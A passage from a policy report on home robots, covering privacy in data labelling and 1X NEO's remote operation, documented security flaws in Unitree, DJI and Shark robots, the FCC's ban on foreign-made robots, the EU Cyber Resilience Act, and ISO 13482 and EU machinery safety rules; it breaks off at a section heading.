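Images have already leaked at the labelling stage. In 2020, test versions of the Roomba, iRobot's robot vacuum, recorded images that iRobot sent to Scale AI, a company that hired workers in Venezuela to label them. Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review in December 2022 that the workers had posted images in closed social media groups. Guo obtained 15 screenshots, including one of a woman sitting on a toilet and one of a child lying on a hallway floor with his face visible.

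iRobot said the images came from modified development robots that it had never sold. The people who had them at home were employees and paid volunteers, who had signed agreements that video would go to the company for training. The robots also carried a green sticker warning that they were recording. Some testers later told Guo that they felt misled.

Nobody had to break in to leak the images, because the workers needed access to them to do their jobs. The leak is weak evidence about Roombas in ordinary homes, but it is a good reason to ask about labelling when a company plans to train its robots on data from customers' homes. The testers had signed an agreement to help train a vacuum cleaner, but they had not agreed to let a stranger post a picture of them in the bathroom.

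### NEO's rules for remote operators

In June 2026, 1X described NEO as autonomous by default, with Expert Mode as the fallback. How much work its remote operators will do is uncertain. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) described the robot's actions at the time as entirely remote-controlled, and rejected 1X's explanation that the videos would train it to work alone. Sandoval reports that 1X has since announced a software update that it says will reduce human involvement.

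The company has promised several protections. An operator cannot take control without the owner's approval, and lights around the robot's ears change colour during a session, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). Owners also get an app in which they can set the hours when operators may connect, and 1X says it will blur people who do not want to appear. Each of these leaves something exposed:

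| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and set hours | Sessions the owner did not agree to | Other people in the home, who may have had no say |
| No-go zones | An operator steering the robot into a bedroom | Whatever the cameras can see through an open bedroom door |
| Blurring | An operator recognizing people by sight | Voices, letters on the table, photographs on the wall |
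| Ear lights | Sessions that nobody in the room can notice | Visitors who do not know what the colour means |
| Opting out of training | Use of the recordings to improve the robot | The live video that an operator still needs |

Reports also differ on how NEO's no-go zones and blurring work. The Robot Report describes no-go zones as places the robot will never go, while Unpublished describes them as places an operator cannot send it. Under the second description, NEO could still walk into a bedroom marked as a no-go zone by itself with its cameras on. Some reports say NEO blurs whole people and others say it blurs only faces, while Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* presents blurring as a possibility. An unofficial compilation, Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, also lists masking of personal conversations, which would matter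 because blurring does not hide speech.

Cleaners and babysitters see as much of a home as a robot's operator does, but the family has usually met them and may never learn the operator's name. Cleaners also leave with only their memories, while the robot company can copy its recordings and show them to strangers.

1X has published much less about storage than about operators. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers website visits, payment details and job applications, but not video, sound or floor maps from a robot, which are the most sensitive data it will collect. The policy sets no fixed storage period, and 1X's business interest is one factor in how long it keeps data. The right to deletion depends on where the customer lives. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require customers who pay the deposit to confirm that they have read this policy and consent to it. The Terms of Sale may cover the robot's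 data, but 1X shows them to customers only when they buy the robot.

1X says in its FAQ, quoted by TechRadar, that it uses data from household tasks to improve NEO's abilities and safety, does not sell the data or use it to build a profile of the owner, and lets owners opt out. These promises are useful, but a company can change a web page more easily than a signed contract.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classed NEO as a privacy risk in its AI incident monitor when the robot launched. The OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) notes that nobody had reported any actual harm, but this is weak reassurance because no customer had a NEO yet.

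### Why this is easier in a warehouse

A warehouse robot may have the same cameras as a home robot and send its data through the same stages. But the employer knows the premises, decides where the robot goes, and can tell everyone on the shift what it records. People don't sleep or bathe there, and the employer can keep the robot out of the changing rooms. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, for a four-legged robot, mentions performance data that the customer may send to the manufacturer. The customer is typically an organization, which can have a lawyer read the notice and negotiate.

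Workers themselves have less power, since those who object to the cameras may have to accept them or find another job. Constant filming could also let managers time every break. Still, workers are away from the robot once their shift ends, whereas a family lives with it.

### People who never agreed

The pre-order terms bind "the individual placing the pre-order", but a robot in a home records everyone there. Researchers call the others bystanders. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) uses Saqib and colleagues' classification of bystanders into visitors, people who live in the home, and uninvolved people such as neighbours. The robot records family members every day, but the paper notes that they and close friends tend to worry less about monitoring, while visitors who do not know the owner well often feel uneasy.

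Guests have almost no chance to refuse being on camera. 1X advertises that NEO can open the door to them, so they may be in view of its cameras as soon as they arrive. They could ask their host to switch the robot off, but many people would find that rude.

Parents can consent to a home robot recording their toddler, as they do to her medical treatment. But the recordings may show her tantrums and baths over several years, and she may object at 16, when models trained on them will have been in use for a decade.

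A paid carer is in a weaker position than a guest, because refusing may cost her the job. She also has more to fear from the owner than from 1X. The owner can monitor NEO through the app and steer it from anywhere with a virtual reality headset, so the robot could follow her from room to room while her employer watches. The rules for 1X's operators do not obviously help her, since the owner who is watching also gives the approvals.

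The same feature could be dangerous between partners. If one partner bought the robot and controls the account, he could watch the other from a hotel room or after they have separated. A light that shows when a 1X operator has connected protects her from this only if it also comes on when he connects. The safest design would give every adult in the home an account and let any of them end a remote session, including one the buyer has started.

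Some protections for bystanders create new privacy problems. A robot that stopped recording whenever a guest arrived would have to tell guests from residents, probably by recognizing faces, and would then hold biometric data on the whole family. According to TechRadar, Sony could not sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognizes faces, in Illinois because of the state's biometric privacy law. Blurring only the people who object would also require telling people apart, but blurring everyone by default in the video that operators see would not.

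Manufacturers often leave these problems to the owner. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined the English-language privacy policies of major smart home brands and found that if they mentioned bystanders at all, they typically did so in obscure disclaimers that tried to shift responsibility to the device's owner. The policies gave owners almost no practical help in meeting that responsibility.

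### What data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats owners and manufacturers very differently. It does not apply to a person who handles data in the course of a "purely personal or household activity", so an owner who keeps the robot's recordings for family use normally has no duties under it. In the *Ryneš* case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that this exemption did not cover a home camera that also filmed a public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. An owner might likewise lose the exemption if the robot regularly filmed the street while taking out the bins, and would probably lose it by publishing a film of a guest online. It is also unclear whether the exemption would cover an owner who used recordings to supervise a paid carer.

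The exemption does not protect a company that supplies the means of processing the data. A manufacturer that decides to use recordings from homes for training needs a legal basis. It has to tell people what it collects, collect no more than it needs and, in many cases, delete data on request. It also has to assess the risks in advance when they are likely to be high. If it relies on consent, the buyer's consent does not cover a partner or a guest. It could instead claim a legitimate interest in improving the robot, but it would have to weigh that interest against the rights of the people in the recordings, with particular care for children. Stricter rules apply to health information, which could include a picture of a named person's heart tablets.

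Home robots could in principle inform guests about the data they collect. Cognite, a Norwegian software company, shows a humanoid at events with a QR code that links to its *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice*. The notice identifies the two companies responsible and lists video, sound and heat signatures among the data the robot may capture. A home robot could carry a similar code and tell guests about its cameras when it opens the door. But a grandmother would find it harder to get away from a robot in the family home than a visitor would at a trade fair.

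These rules will matter little to 1X's first customers, because the company plans to deliver mainly in the United States before expanding in 2027. Only 20 states had data privacy laws in April 2025, according to TechRadar, though some older laws may still apply. California, where 1X has its headquarters, generally forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it, which could be a serious problem for a robot that kept recordings of household conversations.

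### Does the robot need the family's recordings?

Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, defends the company's approach as a "social contract" that buyers accept. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," he told the Wall Street Journal. The argument is that robots need recordings from homes to improve, so somebody has to accept some loss of privacy.

Robots probably need experience of real homes, since kitchens and the things people keep in them vary so much. It is much less clear that the recordings have to come from customers, or that the company needs many from each. 1X lets owners opt out, so it evidently doesn't need recordings from any particular family. In an older post on how it trained its robots, 1X ranked data quality above quantity. A few hundred well-chosen recordings of someone unloading a dishwasher may therefore be more useful than a year of recording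 everything that happens in front of the dishwasher.

Processing data on the robot removes most of the privacy risk from everyday operation. For example, the robot can see a toddler, move around her and discard the image. *Beyond Tasks* (2026) lists on-robot processing among the research directions for robots that live with people, along with collecting less data and making the robot's sensing understandable to users. But what one robot learns then does not reach the others. To share it, a robot could train on its own recordings and send only the changes to its model, although researchers have shown that these changes can sometimes reveal the data used in training.

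Paid volunteers could supply many of the recordings, and they would know what they were agreeing to if the company explained the labelling stage better than iRobot did. 1X is already testing NEO in its employees' homes, though employees may find it hard to say no, and their families and guests are still bystanders. There are also too few volunteers to cover everything. If one home in 1,000 has an unusual feature that the robot can't handle, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 volunteer homes has it, but at least one of 10,000 customers' homes almost certainly would.

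In staged homes, with actors and borrowed furniture, robots observe only people who have agreed to it. These homes are useful for practising known problems, such as a glass on the edge of a table, but they are bad for discovering unknown ones because the people who furnish them can include only what they think of.

Simulation also has limits. Segal reports that conventional simulators model soft objects such as laundry poorly, so 1X built its world model from thousands of hours of recordings made by an earlier robot in homes and offices. In January 2026, 1X announced that NEO could learn partly from internet videos, which should reduce the need for recordings made by operators. The people in those videos never agreed to train a robot either, but most of the videos were already public.

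A sensible approach would use volunteers, staged homes and simulation for ordinary training, and ask customers only for data on rare failures. If the robot dropped a plate, the app could show the owner a 30-second clip, with everyone in it blurred, and ask whether to send it. *For You, Not for Everyone* cites a study of robot-assisted coaching in which people trusted the system more, and found it more appropriate, when they could approve what it disclosed to a human coach. The company would get less data, and some owners would never share a clip, but the arrangement might suit more buyers. When TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes, only 48 of 870 were happy with the idea, while 409 were unsure about it but still wanted a housekeeping robot. The respondents were not a representative sample.

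Remote operation is harder to fix, because an operator cannot fold laundry without seeing the room. But the operator needs only live video, so 1X could delete the footage when the session ends unless the family chooses to donate it. Families could then have their laundry folded without contributing to the training set.

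## Security against intruders and remote takeover

A stranger could break into a home robot through the same connection that lets a remote operator fold a family's laundry. The intruder could then watch and listen, as with a hacked doorbell camera, but could also use the robot's arms to open the front door, turn on the hob or pick up a knife.

An intruder could also switch off a safety function while the robot kept working normally. Suppose a monitor limits a 4-kilogram arm to 0.36 metres per second. If an intruder removed the limit, the family might notice nothing unusual until the arm swung too fast. For a swing at 2 metres per second, the collision formula from ISO's method gives a force of about 600 newtons on an adult's chest, more than twice the industrial limit.

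An intruder could also cause harm by triggering a safety function. Stopping usually protects people, but a robot that stopped while helping a frail man out of a chair could leave him hanging from its arms. Makers therefore have to prevent intruders from triggering the stop as well as from disabling it.

### Why a failure rate does not cover intruders

Engineers can estimate how often a contactor fails by switching many of them until they wear out, but they have no similar way to estimate how often somebody will try to break into a robot, or succeed. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a specification on security for safety-related controls, warns that an attack can leave a machine unable to operate safely. A level d rating shows that a stop rarely fails by itself, but not whether an outsider could disable it.

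Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, set out the difference. Instead of starting with how likely a hazard is, security engineers start with the threat and the access an attacker has, and they count losses other than injury, such as stolen information. The usual protections against random faults also work differently against an intruder:

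| Protection | Against a random fault | Against an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Two contactors instead of one | Both rarely stick at once | Someone who controls the safety controller can keep both closed |
| A stop test every morning | Reveals a broken stop within a day | Altered software can report that the test succeeded |
| Years without a failure | Good evidence of reliability | Weak evidence, because perhaps nobody has tried |
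| A light arm with weak motors | Limits the harm | Limits the harm just as well |

Failures caused deliberately can also happen all at once. The 1,000 or so dangerous failures a year that level d allows among a million home robots would be scattered across different days and homes. If a shared flaw let an intruder into 1% of the robots, he could disable the safety functions in 10,000 homes in one evening.

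Industry has a separate scale for security in IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems. It grades protection by the threat it should withstand, from accidental tampering to skilled groups with extensive resources, according to *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021). This grading is more useful than a failure rate, but a robot's protection can weaken over time even if the robot doesn't change, because attackers get better tools.

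Software that prevents accidents may not prevent sabotage. In *Not an Accident* (October 2026), Bao, Li and colleagues deliberately made the collision-avoidance software on a real Unitree G1 humanoid fail, with only an ordinary user's access.

One remedy is to design the safety functions so that an intruder can't change them. A stop button wired directly to the motors' power supply works whatever has happened to the robot's software. Wheeled robots have another advantage over legged ones here, because a legged robot that has to balance while it stops depends on software that an intruder might be able to change.

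### Vacuums that strangers could reach

Many of the documented cases involve robot vacuums, which are far more common in homes than humanoids. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, the researchers Giese and Luedtke showed that an outsider could turn on the cameras and microphones of Ecovacs home robots (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, *Cybersecurity AI*, 2026).

In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that DJI's servers also gave him access to nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, including their live video, microphones and floor plans. According to TechSpot, he could steer them too. TechSpot puts the total above 10,000 devices because it includes DJI's portable power stations, which the same servers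 controlled.

Azdoufal went to the technology news site The Verge, which contacted DJI, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. DJI fixed the flaw and paid him $30,000, according to the Taiwanese news report *大疆機器人吸塵器爆嚴重漏洞 數千家庭恐遭遠端監控* (商傳媒, 2026).

A flaw in Shark's vacuums may have affected many more homes. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how a researcher known as tokay0 bought two of them and used one to take control of the other. On models with the right hardware, he could get live video, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. In 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers on the network, and about 674,000 gave a reply linked to the feature that accepts commands. These are counts of machines that may have been exposed, not machines that were hacked, and there is no public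 evidence that criminals used the flaw.

Both flaws were on the companies' side of the connection, so a strong Wi-Fi password did not protect owners. This also made the flaws easier to fix, and Shark had corrected its servers by 20 July 2026 without owners having to do anything. When the flaw is in the robot's own software, each machine needs an update. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found flaws of this kind in two Eufy vacuums, and owners have to check that they have version 1.6.4 or later, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*.

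Attackers also need less expertise than they used to. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave an AI security agent the names of three consumer robots and found 38 flaws, with people guiding the work. One set of flaws let them send commands to 267 robot lawnmowers. Another could let someone up to about 70 metres away turn off the suction that holds a window-cleaning robot to the glass. The team works with Alias Robotics, which developed the agent and has an interest in showing that robots are insecure. Still, IOActive (2026), a security firm that published research on robots nine years earlier, also concludes that attackers no longer need specialist knowledge.

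### Humanoids that could infect each other

*SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid security, found no major publicly documented attack on a humanoid as of August 2025. The next month, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that would let an attacker take complete control of several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. An infected robot could take over other Unitree robots nearby without human help. The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

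In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a different way to take over a G1, the robot that Siemens made stop safely in its cell, from nearby. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his warning that an intruder could disable collision detection on a robot weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), which could then run into a child. Laflamme also showed that one hacked G1 could attack another, though he tested this on only two robots in one room.

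Unitree responded much better this time. It paid Laflamme a reward, and it fixed its servers before he published his findings. But on 28 August, owners still had no confirmed software update to install on their robots, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The flaw had been public for five days when Unitree released an update on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it.

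The Vision 60, a robot dog from the American company Ghost Robotics, has had similar problems. Three Spanish researchers found that people on its internal Wi-Fi could steer it and watch its video without logging in. Another flaw could lock out the real operator. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on the flaws and knew of no fix as of early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

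The same article covers a new public database of robot flaws. Of its 255 records specific to robots, 49.8% have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. The database's compilers judge that 31.8% of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety. Researchers tend to study robots that they can buy cheaply, so the database may not represent home robots. Some flaws without confirmed evidence of a fix may also have been fixed.

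### One router and no administrator

Attackers can target factory robots too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe Akerbeltz, an early demonstration of ransomware (software that locks a machine until its owner pays) for Universal Robots' industrial arms. According to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020), a flaw in MiR's mobile robots let anyone connected to the robots' network copy their stored indoor maps. IEC warns that suppliers' now-routine remote access to industrial machines adds to the risk.

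But a factory usually has someone whose job is to deal with this. Its IT staff can put robots on a separate network, so that a virus on an office laptop cannot easily spread to them. They can test an update on one robot before installing it on fifty, and schedule the installation for when the line is not running. IEC's specification also sets out how the supplier of a safety device, the machine's maker, the integrator and the user should pass on security information. A household has one router for the robot, the laptops and often the guests' phones, and probably nobody who reads security advisories.

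Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advises Unitree owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. Putting a home robot on the router's guest network would be sensible because a hacked robot could then less easily reach the family's computers. But this would not have protected owners from the DJI or Shark flaws, and a family cannot cut off a robot that needs a remote operator. Some humanoids also stay connected when nobody is operating them. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that the humanoid it examined kept sending detailed data about its state to outside servers.

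1X's rule that operators need the owner's approval would protect against intruders only if the robot itself enforced it. If 1X's servers checked the approval, a flaw like DJI's could let an intruder approve their own access. It would be safer to require somebody in the home to press a button on the robot before anyone could move its arms remotely. That would prevent remote use of the arms when nobody was home, which some buyers would dislike.

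Updates also create a conflict between safety and security. Safety engineers prefer to test one version of the software and leave it alone, whereas security engineers want to fix a flaw within days. Running the monitor on its own computer reduces the conflict, because the maker can then patch the camera and Wi-Fi software quickly without repeating every safety test. The robot also has to reject false updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (February 2026) reported a weakness in how Unitree protects its updates. The weakness apparently affected all of Unitree's current products, though nobody had publicly documented a way to install a harmful update.

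### The American ban on new foreign robots

The United States took a very different approach on 28 July 2026, when its telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), put many foreign-made robots on the Covered List, which names equipment that it considers a security risk. The agency calls these robots "advanced robotic devices". New models of these robots can no longer get the FCC authorization that most electronic devices need before they can be imported or sold in the country. According to the FCC (2026), national security agencies had decided that such robots made the US supply chain vulnerable and created a cybersecurity risk. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) quotes their concern that hostile actors could use robots' data to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

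The definition covers robots that move along the ground, can operate at a distance from a person, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station, and have sensors, a network connection and control software. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* lists humanoids and four-legged robots among them. The FCC has since clarified that robot vacuums also count, according to *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners* (Schenck, 2026).

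The ban exempts stationary industrial robots, so a foreign arm bolted to a factory floor should still be allowed, but it probably covers mobile warehouse robots, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. It affects almost every kind of home robot but only some industrial ones. This is one of the few requirements that clearly favours industry over homes, and the reason is unrelated to physical hazards in the home.

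A robot counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Morrison Foerster notes that the parts requirement does not apply to commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include many home robots. All other robots count as foreign-produced, including those that American companies make in Canada or Japan.

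People can keep using robots they already own, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC authorized before the ban. Makers of new foreign models can ask the Department of War (the Pentagon) for a "Conditional Approval" until 1 January 2028. Applicants must disclose their owners, their suppliers and who is responsible for software updates, and submit a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States, according to Allen, Egan and colleagues in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*. Vacuum Wars reports that the first approvals, on 9 September 2026, went to four Husqvarna lawnmowers.

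### Does it matter where the factory is?

Supporters of the ban argue that the United States has acted before foreign robots become as entrenched in homes and factories as foreign equipment did in telecoms networks. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* makes this case and welcomes the protected market the ban gives American manufacturers.

The security argument is strongest when the maker itself could be the intruder. A company that controls a robot's updates can change what the robot does without breaking in, and its government may be able to force it to. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree's robots had been sending data to servers in China without disclosing it, and that the data could include sound and video. Testing a robot before sale would not rule out a harmful update two years later, so it is reasonable to ask who controls the company.

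But the place of production is a poor guide to who controls the software. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) explains that the test depends on where the robot is manufactured and what its parts cost, not where it was designed. The government asks where the onboard software comes from only if the maker needs a waiver. A robot built in Ohio that takes its updates from a server in Shenzhen could qualify as domestic without anyone examining the server. A robot from a Japanese company with excellent security would need approval. Manufacturing Dive reports that the ban also affects trade partners such as Germany and South Korea.

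The location of a factory also does little to prevent ordinary mistakes. DJI and Shark would have had the same flaws in their servers if they had assembled their vacuums in the United States. A ban on new models does not protect people who already own a flawed one. Security Point Break's *FCC Router Restrictions Draw Scrutiny from Security Experts* (2026) reported the same objection when the FCC listed foreign-made home routers in March.

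The ban could make existing robots less secure. FCC rules normally prohibit changes to listed equipment, including software updates, but the agency has waived this rule until at least 1 January 2029 for updates that protect consumers. The Gadgeteer's *Why the FCC could make your next robot vacuum harder to buy* (2026) notes that what happens after that is unsettled, although ordinary changes to apps and cloud services should generally remain possible. Shark could then still correct its servers, but Eufy might not be allowed to release a fix like version 1.6.4. A person who buys an affected vacuum in December 2026 can count on only about two years of permitted updates. The FCC could solve this problem by making the waiver permanent for security fixes, and there seems to be no security reason not to.

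### How long a maker has to provide updates

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, regulates products by their security rather than their origin. It applies to most products sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, and to the maker's own cloud services if the product needs them to work. A flaw like DJI's or Shark's would fall within its scope. It exempts some products that have their own rules, such as medical devices, so a care robot sold as one could fall outside it.

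A maker has to assess the security risks, sell the product without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and protect it against unauthorized access. It also has to fix flaws throughout a stated support period and normally provide security updates free of charge. The support period has to reflect how long people are expected to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends before they pay.

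Since 11 September 2026, the Act as adopted has required makers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Robots that reach the EU market before then have to meet those duties only if the maker later modifies the robots substantially, although the reporting duty covers older robots too. A humanoid that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore legally have weaker security than one that arrives a month later.

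The Act would probably have helped with several of the cases above, since it requires makers to have a process for handling researchers' reports, which Unitree evidently lacked in 2025. It would not guarantee that a robot resists attack, because most makers can assess their own products and even a careful maker will miss some flaws. Five years of support is also short for a robot that costs as much as a car, so the rule that ties support to expected use may matter more. Nobody yet knows how long a home humanoid lasts, so it is unclear how strictly the authorities will apply that rule.

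No law can make a bankrupt company write updates, but the Act requires a maker that is closing down to warn the authorities and, as far as it can, its users. Owners would then be safest taking the robot offline, though it could no longer do any chores that depended on remote operators, which might include folding laundry. A maker could prepare for this by designing the robot's basic chores and all of its safety functions to work without a connection.

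## The standards and laws a home robot must meet

The Cyber Resilience Act and the FCC's list don't cover physical safety, such as whether a robot's elbow can crush a hand. Conformity assessment is the process by which a maker shows that a product meets the safety requirements that apply to it. Sometimes the maker does this alone and signs a declaration, and sometimes an independent body has to agree. A company selling a home humanoid could do most of this assessment alone in the EU, and in the United States it would need no government approval of the robot's physical safety. In mid-2026, the standard that best fits such a robot was still unfinished.

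### Why ISO 13482 needed rewriting

ISO published the first edition of ISO 13482 in 2014. It covered three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants such as powered leg supports, and carriers that transport people. In its proposal to revise the standard, ISO said that the committee had little real-world experience to draw on and paid too little attention to how kinds of robot differ, and that the requirements did not fully reflect what robot makers could buy. For example, a small company cannot meet a requirement for highly reliable sensors that detect people if nobody sells any that fit a household robot.

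Few companies seem to have used the first edition. The proposal mentions experience from certifying the robots of "several" manufacturers, a small number for the main safety standard in its field. Makers of robot vacuums, the most common home robots, also had little reason to use it because those robots have their own appliance standards.

ISO members voted on a draft of the second edition of ISO 13482 between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue entry, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still listed the final draft as in the approval phase. The testing company Intertek already calls the European version "EN ISO 13482:2026" on its webinar page, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so it evidently expected the new edition in 2026. A maker cannot safely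 design to the old edition, which ISO is about to withdraw, or to a draft that might still change.

### What the 2024 draft contains

The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots in homes and businesses. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people and gives wearable robots their own chapter. It also adds clauses on robots that use lifts, cyber security and data privacy, although ISO limits the draft's scope "primarily to human safety". Anyone following the finished standard would therefore have to consider the family's recordings, which the general method in ISO 12100 leaves out.

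Several clauses address problems that arise mainly outside factories. One covers moving the robot in an emergency, for example if it is blocking the only way out of a burning kitchen. Others cover whether people notice the robot, the mental stress it causes, and its autonomous decisions.

The draft also has the maker derive the required reliability of each safety function, called its performance level, from the usual factors in a risk estimate. A function that stops the arm when a hand is in the elbow might therefore need a higher level in a home than in a warehouse. The annex on these levels is binding for anyone who claims to follow the standard. The comparable list for industrial robots is only guidance, and a designer can depart from it after a more thorough risk assessment, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

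The draft excludes toys, flying robots, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour, among others. Three of its limits matter particularly for home humanoids:

- It has no requirements for transporting people, so it offers little help to the maker of a robot that carries a frail man from his chair to his bed.
- It does not apply to robots made before its publication date, which could exclude the first home humanoids.
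- It does apply to a robot with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope, so a maker cannot avoid it by also selling the robot to warehouses.

The draft's treatment of children is thin on an important point, how fast people approach a machine. For this it relies on an older standard, the source of the 1.6 metres per second in the light curtain formula. A footnote requires makers who use such data to consider whether it is relevant to the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children". The warning is sensible, but makers still have to find a better number themselves.

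### Rules for living together

In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues that the revision misses the hardest part of home safety. The robot changes what people do, which changes what the robot detects and does next, so safety depends on how they behave together. Lee says the revision has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from this interaction.

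Suppose a grandmother learns that the robot always stops for her, so she no longer looks before crossing its path. After a few months, she starts leaning on its arm when she gets up. The home would then be more dangerous, even though the robot could still pass every test it passed in its first week.

Part of the criticism is misplaced. No ISO standard has an enforcement mechanism, because legislators, authorities and courts are responsible for enforcement. The draft also gives more attention to testing than Lee's summary suggests. Most of the hazards it covers, including autonomous decisions, have a subclause on verification and validation. But a requirement to test something is much weaker without a pass mark, and the draft's annexes give worked examples of safety evaluations only for boarding lifts and braking distance.

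The committee's best defence is that it lacked the data to set good limits. Nobody has measured how hard a robot can safely push a frail 85-year-old, or how quickly people stop paying attention to a robot. An invented limit could do harm, because makers would design to it and the law might presume that their robots were safe, whereas leaving the limit out at least keeps the gap visible.

That defence does not address Lee's complaint that older adults, often the intended users of care robots, have no systematic representation in the groups writing the standard. A committee has to decide whose way of walking counts as normal, and it could involve older people in that decision now, without waiting for better measurements.

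### ISO 25874 and UL 3300

ISO is also working on ISO 25874, which would set out safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. Common requirements would suit a humanoid that works in a warehouse one year and a kitchen the next, but the project's scope excludes industrial robots covered by ISO 10218 and service robots covered by ISO 13482, so the standard may end up mainly filling the gaps between them. The scope allows for service robot users "with any age or ability", but it also excludes lifting people and handling dangerous loads, which probably rules out the frail man and arguably the pan of hot oil. In April 2026, the standard was only a second working draft, an early stage at which almost anything can change.

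UL 3300 is an American standard for robots used in service, communication, information, education and entertainment. Intertek presents it as the North American counterpart to ISO 13482. Compliance is generally voluntary, but a retailer or insurer can require it, and a certificate may help a company defend itself after an accident.

Another new standard, EN IEC 62849, was published in January 2026 and sets out tests for household robots other than floor cleaners, according to iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026). The tests measure performance, not safety, so a robot could do very well on them and still have an elbow that crushes fingers.

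### Who assesses the robot in the European Union

From 20 January 2027, machines sold in the EU must meet *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It requires makers to take into account that consumers know less about machines than professionals do. It also protects pets and property "where appropriate", so it may cover an injury to a cat's tail, which ISO leaves out.

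It is unclear whether a home robot counts as machinery under this law. The regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and gives a washing machine with Wi-Fi as an example. A humanoid that does the laundry is also electrical, connected and intended for domestic work. But the regulation is meant to cover new machinery that learns and works in unstructured surroundings, and the ISO 13482 draft has an annex linking it to the regulation's requirements. A general-purpose robot with strong arms therefore seems more like machinery than an appliance, especially if its maker also sells it to warehouses, though a maker could still argue the opposite.

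If the robot is machinery, the maker normally does the assessment itself. The maker carries out a risk assessment, prepares a technical file, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the robot. The mark is therefore the maker's own statement that the robot meets the law, and does not by itself mean anyone else has tested it.

Makers have a much easier job if the European Commission has formally listed a harmonised standard for their robots. It listed both parts of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, on 7 September 2026, although IBF Solutions notes that this was under the old Machinery Directive, which the regulation replaces in January. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), makers without a listed standard have to base their risk assessment on current technical standards and, to limit their liability, also consider the state of science and technology. When standards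 are late, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", but it first has to allow a reasonable period of up to a year after the standards were due. For standards due in January 2026, that year ends at about the time the regulation starts to apply.

The risk assessment must cover software updates that the maker foresees. If a later change that the maker did not plan creates a new risk requiring new protective measures, the robot needs a new assessment. A maker could try to avoid reassessment by describing its planned updates broadly, so the authorities will have to decide whether a description such as "the robot will learn new chores" is specific enough for those updates to count as foreseen.

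### The outside check for safety functions that learn

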